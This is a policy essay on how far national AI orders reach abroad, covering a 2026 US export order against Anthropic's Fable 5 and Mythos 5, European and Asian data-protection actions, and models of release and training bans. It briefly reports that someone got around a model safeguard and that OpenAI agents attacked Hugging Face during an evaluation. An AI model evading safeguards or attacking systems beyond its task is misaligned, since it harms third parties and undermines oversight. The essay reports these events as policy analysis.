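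To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would therefore have had to check its own users, rely on business customers to check theirs, and keep foreign employees away from models they might be maintaining. A rough check was risky because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. In the cost model, D, the cost of keeping two versions, was extremely high that evening. Both groups would have used the same model, so all of the cost lay in telling the users apart.

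Some of that burden would ease with time. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that defence contractors and chipmakers have employed foreign staff under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that specify who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. A plan includes staff screening, security measures and training, and some employees may still need individual licences. Anthropic could have adopted one for its workforce, but doing so would have taken longer than an evening.

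The government had also asked for more than a ban on foreigners. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. When Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, it gave officials roughly what they had demanded that afternoon. It is unclear whether officials chose the nationality rule with that result in mind.

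Anthropic may also have had its own reasons for a full shutdown. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that it may have served a political purpose. American customers who lost the model had a reason to complain to Washington. The technical explanation is credible, but because of this other possible motive, the shutdown is not clear evidence that a split was impossible.

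### The dispute over the safeguards

Government officials and Anthropic agreed that someone had got around a safeguard, but disagreed about how much it mattered. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had found the flaw, Amodei refused to fix it, and the administration imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access.

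Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that the administration was also worried that Chinese developers might copy the model through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A ban on foreign users addresses that concern more directly than it addresses a faulty safeguard, which an American criminal could also exploit.

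In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that the flaw gave users no dangerous ability unique to Mythos. It believed no current developer could make a model perfectly resistant to techniques that exploit such flaws. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled every model with a comparable flaw, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

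Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software weaknesses. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both claims come from the company, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response did not seem to fit the report's contents.

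These findings do not fully address the government's case. An administration official told Axios that officials did not consider other models a threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic judged the flaw by what the researchers had obtained with it, while officials seem to have been thinking about what someone might obtain from the same model with a better technique. Testing weaker models can show that what the researchers obtained was harmless, but it provides little evidence about what a better technique might obtain.

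Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by several agencies and said that none was required.

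Lawyers doubted that the department had the authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

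The harder question was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer abroad sends a question to a server and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now.

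Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's probable argument about distillation, that people who can question a model often enough can copy its abilities, and finds it weak. A programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. Rozenshtein (2026), however, considers the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. An American Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, a week before the government withdrew it.

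### Access returns in two steps

In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions without a licence. The permission covered the institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable to everyone.

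Within two weeks, it had therefore become possible to give some users access and not others, but the criterion had changed. The first letter divided people by nationality, while the second used a list of organisations, so a French analyst at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 while an American at an unlisted one could not. Anthropic could easily apply this rule because it already supplied Mythos 5 only to selected partners and knew who they were. The extra time and the government's decision to drop the nationality criterion both helped.

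The partial return is therefore weak evidence about a mass-market product. Anthropic never offered a version of Fable 5 for Americans only. It could presumably have asked every customer for identity documents, as banks do, but many might have refused, and the checks would still have missed people who used the model through another company's software. The controls ended before anyone found out whether such checks could work.

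On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the time between the first letter and the last at 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to expand access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

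Foreign organisations had lost the most and had the least influence over the outcome. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. European officials had a law that let them fine Anthropic for breaking their rules, but it gave them no way to make an American company serve them against its own government's orders.

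### What the American order changed

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

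Anthropic announced this safeguard for Fable 5 as a whole, not only for American users. A programmer in Nairobi therefore got both the added protection and the added inconvenience because of a decision in Washington. The rule came from the developer's own government and directly concerned foreign users, so it spread through legal power over the supplier, even though the result looks like uniform compliance.

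9to5Mac reports that Anthropic also agreed to look actively for security risks, work with the government on procedures for new releases and report malicious activity. The company said it would give designated officials earlier access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

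Other developers faced no such order but may have drawn conclusions from it. One person told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow that process.

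OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". The timing suggests the order gave such requests more weight. But officials might have made the same request without the order, since they were already worried about the cyber capabilities of new models.

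The order was narrow even while it lasted. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, and so did every rival's. A customer who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model the same evening. The order also did not forbid Anthropic from training new models, and Chatham House notes that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development.

A longer ban on foreign employees might have disrupted the developer's laboratory. Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, so the figure overstates the share of staff at risk. Still, unlike a block on one country's users, a nationality rule can disrupt a developer's laboratory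 as well as its sales.

### Italy's order to OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected under the GDPR that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, lacked a clear legal ground for using it in training, and did not check whether ChatGPT's users were old enough. The order did not mention a shutdown, but a chatbot cannot answer users in Italy without processing what they type. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and kept it running everywhere else.

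In this case, OpenAI could comply within a day or so by blocking access from Italy, and lose only one national market. Some Italians got around the block with virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from another country, but OpenAI did not have to identify every Italian user.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had made changes that reached different groups of people:

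- In Italy, it asked returning users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.
- Across Europe, it offered a form through which people could object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
- For users worldwide, it introduced a setting on 25 April that let them turn off their chat history and keep those conversations out of training.

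The worldwide setting is the best candidate for a de facto effect. It launched three days before the service returned to Italy and addressed one of the regulator's main concerns. But OpenAI said it had been working on the feature for months and did not attribute it to the ban. Even if the order only brought the launch forward, users outside Europe got a control they could use without relying on Italian law, though they did not get the European right to object.

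Other European regulators did not copy the block, even though they enforced the same law as the Garante. Instead, they set up a joint task force to coordinate their investigations of ChatGPT.

### Stopping training on one region's data

Some regulators have tried to stop a company from training on certain data while leaving the finished product online. Ireland's Data Protection Commission did this in August 2024, when it took X, Elon Musk's social network, to the Irish High Court over its use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made the commitment permanent.

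X gave this undertaking in court, so the judges never had to decide whether the training was lawful. X also kept Grok available in Europe. The company could separate the data by the user's region and continue to train on posts from Kenya or the United States. If it trained a single Grok for the whole world, the undertaking affected the model everyone used, as the pause in Meta's training may have done.

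The agreement was less clear about posts already used to train Grok. Removing a post's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the stored post, so a regulator that acts after training may have to either accept the model or demand a new one. In April 2025, the Irish commission opened a broader inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok.

The same commission asked Meta to pause training on posts by adult Europeans, and the pause lasted about 11 months. Meta could train on other data in the meantime. It resumed training on the posts in May 2025, after giving users more information and an easier way to object.

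On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. Two weeks later, Meta also switched off its generative AI features in Brazil, which the order had not required. The ANPD lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta promised to notify users, make it easier for them to object to the use of their data, and leave out the data of people under 18.

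Brazilians lost Meta's AI features for a time but gained a right to object. Meta did not give Americans the same right, just as some companies had limited GDPR rights to Europeans. Meta went further than the order required by withdrawing the features, but only in Brazil. It may have been cautious while the rules were unsettled, or it may have wanted Brazilians to see what they had lost because of the order.

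### When the company is abroad

On 30 January 2025, the Garante similarly ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide, to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, but the Garante disagreed.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before. That made it harder for new users to install, but people who already had the app or used the website could often still reach the service. Italians could also run DeepSeek's downloadable models on their own computers without sending data to China. The order concerned the personal data that DeepSeek handled, so it did not apply to those copies.

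South Korea's regulator had more success with the same company. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 and resumed them in April, after revising its privacy terms. Existing users kept access throughout. Neither country's action changed the model that DeepSeek offered elsewhere.

The two DeepSeek cases differ from the American one mainly in how much power the government had over the company. Anthropic has its headquarters, staff and servers in the United States, and within hours it obeyed an order it considered unjustified. DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy. A regulator in that position depends on intermediaries such as app stores, which can do little more than restrict new installations.

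### Grok's image tools

At the start of 2026, people were using Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California also investigated or threatened action.

X first limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it would stop that account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also said it would block users from generating images of real people in such clothing, but only where this was illegal. Malaysia restored access to Grok later that month, and Indonesia did so, with conditions, on 1 February.

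In the same announcement, X made one restriction on the product global and kept another regional. Reputation may explain the difference. The edited photographs had provoked disgust in nearly every market, so X had little to gain by still allowing them anywhere. It may have expected more demand for images that some countries permit. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks probably added to the pressure, but they coincided with action in larger markets, so their separate effect cannot be measured.

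Reporters who tested Grok in the weeks after the global rule was promised could still get it to produce sexualised images of people who had not agreed to them. Announcing a global rule therefore does not show that a company enforces it effectively in any country.

### What each order attached to

The orders differ in the line they drew between what a company could and could not continue to do.

| Case | What the order or agreement attached to | What the company did there | What happened elsewhere | What remained |
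|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT (2023) | Data of people in Italy | Blocked the service for about four weeks | Service continued | Age check in Italy, objection form in Europe, chat-history setting worldwide |
| Ireland and X (2024) | Europeans' posts from a set period | Stopped using them for training | Training on other posts continued | A permanent commitment |
| Ireland and Meta (2024) | Adult Europeans' posts | Paused training on them for about 11 months | Training on other data continued | More information and an easier way to object |
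| Brazil and Meta (2024) | Brazilians' data | Stopped training on it and withdrew AI features | Both continued | A simpler way to object in Brazil |
| Italy and DeepSeek (2025) | Data of people in Italy | Disputed that the law applied | Service continued | App harder to get, weights still available |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok (2026) | Territory | Lost access for weeks, then promised new limits | Service continued with new limits | One worldwide restriction, one regional |
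| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Two models, by users' nationality | Switched both off for everyone | The same | New safeguard worldwide, promises to the US government |

Companies found it easiest to restrict a service by country. OpenAI could block Italian connections at little cost, and a government can ask internet providers to block a service without the company's help. As the cost model predicts, no company in the table voluntarily extended a territorial block to the rest of the world.

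A company can easily separate personal data by region before training if it knows where each user lives, as a social network usually does. Separating text collected from the open web is harder, because a page about an Italian may come from anywhere. OpenAI's objection form left part of this work to the people concerned, who had to identify themselves and object. None of these orders forced a company to withdraw a trained model worldwide because it contained one region's data.

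Nationality was the most difficult criterion to apply, at least for a public service with a few hours' notice. It is also an unusual one, because most regulators act for people in their own territory and have no reason to consider a user's nationality. Export control officials do, because they want to keep a technology from foreigners wherever they are. Their orders are therefore more likely not to fit the categories online services use to sort customers.

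The US letter named two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which made it easy for Anthropic to leave everything else running. If the government had instead described a level of capability, Anthropic would have had to work out which of its other products were covered, and its competitors might have had to do the same. Naming the models let officials stop both quickly and completely, and it left customers free to replace them that night.

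## How far a halt ordered by one country would reach

Past orders to stop an AI system were narrow. A government that wanted to stop a whole class of models could write its order in three ways, each with different effects abroad:

- A release ban forbids companies to offer certain models in the country.
- A training condition allows a model on the market only if its developer did not train it in a forbidden way, for example with more than a set amount of computing power.
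- A training ban forbids developers under the government's jurisdiction to train certain models, wherever they plan to sell them.

A company can escape a country's release ban or training condition by giving up its customers there, but this doesn't work for a training ban, because that ban applies to the company itself.

### Why a release ban stops at the border

In the earlier example, a company earned 80 outside the strict market and 20 inside it, and paid 5 to comply there. L was the profit it would lose abroad by selling the compliant version everywhere, and D was the cost of maintaining a second version. The table compares the documentation duty from that example with a release ban and two training conditions.

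| Choice | Documentation duty (L = 1, D = 6) | Release ban | Mild training condition (L = 10, D = 30) | Severe training condition (L = 20, D = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the strict market | 80 | **80** | 80 | **80** |
| Sell two versions | 89 | No lawful version to sell | 65 | 65 |
| Follow the rule everywhere | **94** | 0 | **85** | 75 |

Under a release ban, a company earns nothing in the strict market, whatever it does elsewhere. It still earns 80 if it withdraws only from that market, and 0 if it follows the ban worldwide. Halting sales of a model in one country also gives the company nothing it can reuse in others, whereas a documentation duty leaves it with a reusable record-keeping system.

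A larger strict market would not change this choice. If it supplied 90 of the company's 100, the company would still rather earn the remaining 10 than nothing. Bradford's market-size condition is therefore irrelevant once the strict market is closed to the model. Bad publicity abroad could persuade the company to extend the ban, but only if it threatened the entire 80.

A release ban can still affect other countries if the government announces it before the company trains the model. Suppose training would cost 90 and the company expects to earn 100 across all markets, including 20 from the country with the ban. Without that country it expects only 80, so it doesn't train the model, and customers in other countries don't get it either. A ban in a market of this size would eliminate only models that cost between 80 and 100 to train, which would have been barely profitable. If the country supplied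 60 of the 100, the ban would eliminate any model that cost between 40 and 100 to train.

The changes a company makes to get a ban lifted may also reach users abroad. OpenAI's chat-history setting and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 both went to users worldwide.

### A condition on how companies train models

A training condition is more likely to spread than a halt, because a company can satisfy it and keep selling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). He proposed this for American developers, but another government could make the same waiting period a condition of selling models in its market.

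In the example, training a second model is too expensive under either condition, so the company either trains every model by the strict country's rule or leaves. It stays if the rule costs it less than 15 abroad. It therefore accepts the mild condition, which changes the model everyone uses, and leaves under the severe one.

A large enough market could lead the company to follow the severe condition worldwide, even though a small market could not. Suppose the strict market supplied 40 of the 100 and the condition still cost the company a quarter of its foreign profit, now 15 out of 60. The company would earn 80 by following the rule everywhere, compared with 60 if it withdrew.

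A rule that slows training a little might spread only for a time, because L depends on what competitors sell. If every leading developer wants the strict market and obeys the condition, none falls behind. But if some competitors ignore that market and train without the restriction, their models will improve faster and L will rise. If L began at 10 and rose by 3 every six months, it would reach 16 after a year, and the company would do better to leave the market.

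A regulator would also struggle to check compliance, since a finished model reveals little about how its developer trained it. Officials would need records from data centres in other countries. A developer could also train a forbidden model, keep it inside the company, and use its answers to train another model for sale. Unless the condition also covers the models used to build a product, the developer could technically meet it while continuing the work the government wanted to stop.

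### Why a training ban removes a model from every market

When a government forbids a developer to train a model, the developer cannot offer that model in any country, so the ban affects customers abroad even without a Brussels effect. The developer can keep selling its existing models unless the order covers those too.

Lifting a training ban would also take longer to have an effect. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 the day after the US government withdrew its licence requirement, because the model already existed. After a training ban, a developer would have to train and test a model before releasing it.

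A training ban applies to people, companies and facilities within the government's legal reach. A foreign developer with none of these in the country can continue, and it may gain customers because a competitor has stopped. Unless the government also banned the release of such models, the foreign developer could even sell its new model in the country that had banned training.

A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 combines the two. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise it as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules in place. They define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the ban covers acquiring and distributing such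 systems as well as developing them. An American company therefore could not replace its own forbidden model with a foreign one.

Even this bill would not directly stop a laboratory in China from training for customers in Kenya. Its sponsors rely on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent that.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. It remained in committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it in the new Congress.

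### The United States, the EU and California

How far each order reaches depends on whether the country has customers that developers want, developers its government can command, or both. Epoch AI counts 12 developers above the EU's computing threshold, of which seven are American, one is European and four are based elsewhere.

| Government | Release ban | Training condition | Training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
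| United States | Developers can still sell the model abroad | Affects foreign developers that want American customers | Stops seven of the 12 developers |
| EU | Developers can still sell the model elsewhere | Could change the worldwide model if it costs little abroad | Stops one of the 12 |
| California | Developers can still sell the model in other states | Same as the EU, with a smaller market | Stops several leading developers until they move |

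A training ban in the United States could remove more AI from the world market than a ban in any other country. The US also has influence over foreign developers through their suppliers. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, writes that the US controls roughly three quarters of the world's frontier AI computing power, but gives no source. If the figure is about right, an order that also covered American-owned data centres would affect the foreign developers that rent them. To cover American companies fully, a ban would have to include their foreign subsidiaries, since Google's AI laboratory, for example, has its headquarters in London.

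An American ban on domestic release alone would, oddly, still let American developers train a model at home and sell it only to foreigners. The June order on Fable 5 aimed for the opposite outcome. A government that considers a model dangerous to everyone would presumably want to control exports too.

The EU already has a power that could work as a release ban for a single model. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a serious risk found in its evaluation. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and give legal force to any commitments the provider offers. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine.

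The Commission's power under Article 93 covers the supply of a model in the EU. If it withdrew an American model, the developer could still train it in the United States and sell it in Nairobi. The Commission would have more influence abroad if it let the model return on condition that the developer fix the underlying fault. A filter for European accounts might meet that condition, but if the fault lay in the training, the developer would probably prefer to repair the one model it sells everywhere. Article 93 also applies only to individual models, so the EU would need a new law to halt a whole class of them.

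The EU's estimated share of the world AI market is close to the 20 percent in the example. A company will give up at most about a fifth of its foreign profit to stay in a market that size. Europe might therefore get developers to accept a short waiting period worldwide, but it probably could not get them to stop training more powerful models, since customers elsewhere would have other suppliers. A European training ban would stop only one of the 12.

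California, by contrast, has a modest market but very important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are nearby. A state training ban could in theory halt more frontier development than a European one. But much of the training happens in data centres in other states, and the companies would challenge any attempt to regulate work there. Congress could also preempt the ban.

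A release ban in a single state would be easier to confine to that state, as Meta showed when it left Texas and Illinois out of a facial recognition test. New York's original RAISE bill contained such a ban, but the legislature later dropped it.

### Would developers move?

A developer facing a training ban at home could try to move abroad. In the example, it could then earn 80 from the rest of the world, or 100 if its former country still let it sell there. Moving would be profitable if it cost less than the developer could then earn, so the objection has some merit, especially against a permanent ban.

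Toma reports that Austria urged the EU to explore attracting Anthropic after American restrictions interrupted access to Fable 5. But he doubts that moving would free the company from American control, because it would still depend on American chips, cloud services and data centres. He puts American companies' share of Europe's cloud market at around 70 percent. A government that controls one essential supply can still put pressure on a company after it moves its offices.

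The developer would also have to take its existing models and staff with it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company that broke the rules could forfeit its intellectual property, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The US government could also apply export controls to the model's weights and restrict what American citizens may do abroad. These measures go beyond a training ban, but a country that had decided to halt its leading industry would probably consider them.

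The reply is much weaker for California. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin would keep its American suppliers, its customers and the work visas of most of its staff, although some employees might refuse to go. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 but kept building cars in California. A training ban in one state would therefore need support from Congress, or from the other states where developers might move.

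The reach of a halt also depends on how long companies expect it to last. Few would rebuild a laboratory abroad to avoid a six-month halt. If they expected it to last for years, they would start looking for another country to work in, perhaps before the law took effect.

### How soon could foreign developers catch up?

If the United States stopped its developers and prevented them from moving, the frontier would stay where it was until a foreign developer reached it. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right and Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would match the last American model within a year, and customers outside the United States could buy an equivalent.

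Chinese developers might not keep up that pace, because part of their progress comes from American models. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for a shortage of computing power. They could still distill existing American models during a halt, but once they had matched those models, they would have no better ones to learn from. A Chinese laboratory that is nine months behind might reach the American level in nine months but take much longer to move beyond it.

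Anthropic says the United States and its allies could extend their lead to between 12 and 24 months if they stopped both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. The company has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, so its estimate deserves some caution. If it is correct, a halt could last about twice as long with those measures as without them before the lead ran out.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the present lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would go on to push the frontier very far. Estimates in months also depend on what people compare. A laboratory can match a rival's score on a coding test before it matches the rival's model in a long cyberattack, and it may have stronger models it has not released. The lead that matters for a halt is in the dangerous ability the government wants to delay.

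Models with downloadable weights further limit the reach of one country's halt. Once a foreign developer publishes one that matches the halted American models, people can run it on their own computers, even in a country with a release ban. A training ban can therefore delay a dangerous ability without preventing it, and how useful the delay is depends on what people do with the time.

### Would other governments copy the halt?

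The catch-up problem would disappear if the other developers' governments also ordered a halt, which a frightening accident might persuade them to do. Malaysia blocked Grok one day after Indonesia did, but other European regulators did not copy Italy's block on ChatGPT.

Both were blocks on a service, and a country with no developer of its own loses little by imposing one. Such a country could also copy a training ban while losing almost nothing, but this would hardly slow development. If the United States halted its own developers, further development would depend on what the few countries with the remaining laboratories decided. Those governments would give up far more by copying the ban than Malaysia gave up by blocking Grok, and their companies would lose the chance to overtake American competitors.

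Siegmann and Anderljung thought China more likely than the United States to copy the EU's AI rules, because it had adopted many EU-inspired laws before. But China could copy rules on record-keeping or transparency and still keep its AI industry. To copy a halt, it would have to stop competing to build the most capable models, possibly just when its main rival had stopped.

The events of 2026 provide a limited test. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in September Amodei cited the attack when he called for slower development. President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The US and Chinese governments did agree in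 September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but that is far short of a halt.

These reactions followed an attack that caused little economic damage and hurt nobody. A disaster with many deaths could change what governments want, particularly if it convinced them that their own developers' models endangered them, which would give them a reason to stop even if others continued. But an accident can also make a government more eager to build defensive AI, so governments might not copy a halt even after such a disaster.

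### What advocates of slowing down propose

Many people who want slower AI development assume that one country's restraint will not spread by itself. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatures when thezvi discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

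The frontier AI developers' letter calls for international coordination but does not ask for a halt. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument as saying that no company or country can slow things down alone. The letter says the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow down deliberately, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the companies might gain by slowing down together, but each fears losing if it slows down alone.

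Amodei (2026) proposes three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, developers in democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step unilaterally. Amodei says that some coordination among companies would need government support because of legal obstacles, and that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

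Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" to make models safer, but an American slowdown alone could not reliably provide that if Chinese developers are only six to 12 months behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against distillation. His plan depends on these measures to keep others from overtaking during the delay.

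In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He still wants American authorities to be able to block the training or internal use of a particular model that poses an unacceptable risk. Such a training ban would keep that model from customers everywhere, but competitors could continue if their own models met the safety standards.

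Amodei expects some safety practices to spread without a law. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. Competition for staff and reputation can spread practices that make a company more attractive to work for, but it does much less to spread a delay that reduces a company's lead. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. If Chinese developers did not slow down too, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or about a ninth of a 12-month one.

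Supporters of a full ban consider this too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, the bill's sponsor in the House, responded to the sequel by saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether to stop and what American law should forbid. Neither expects market forces to extend an American halt to China, and both include export controls in their plans.

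thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, his main objection is that other countries would not take part, and a verifiable treaty could answer it. If he would still refuse, he is relying on his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and no amount of international agreement would change his mind.
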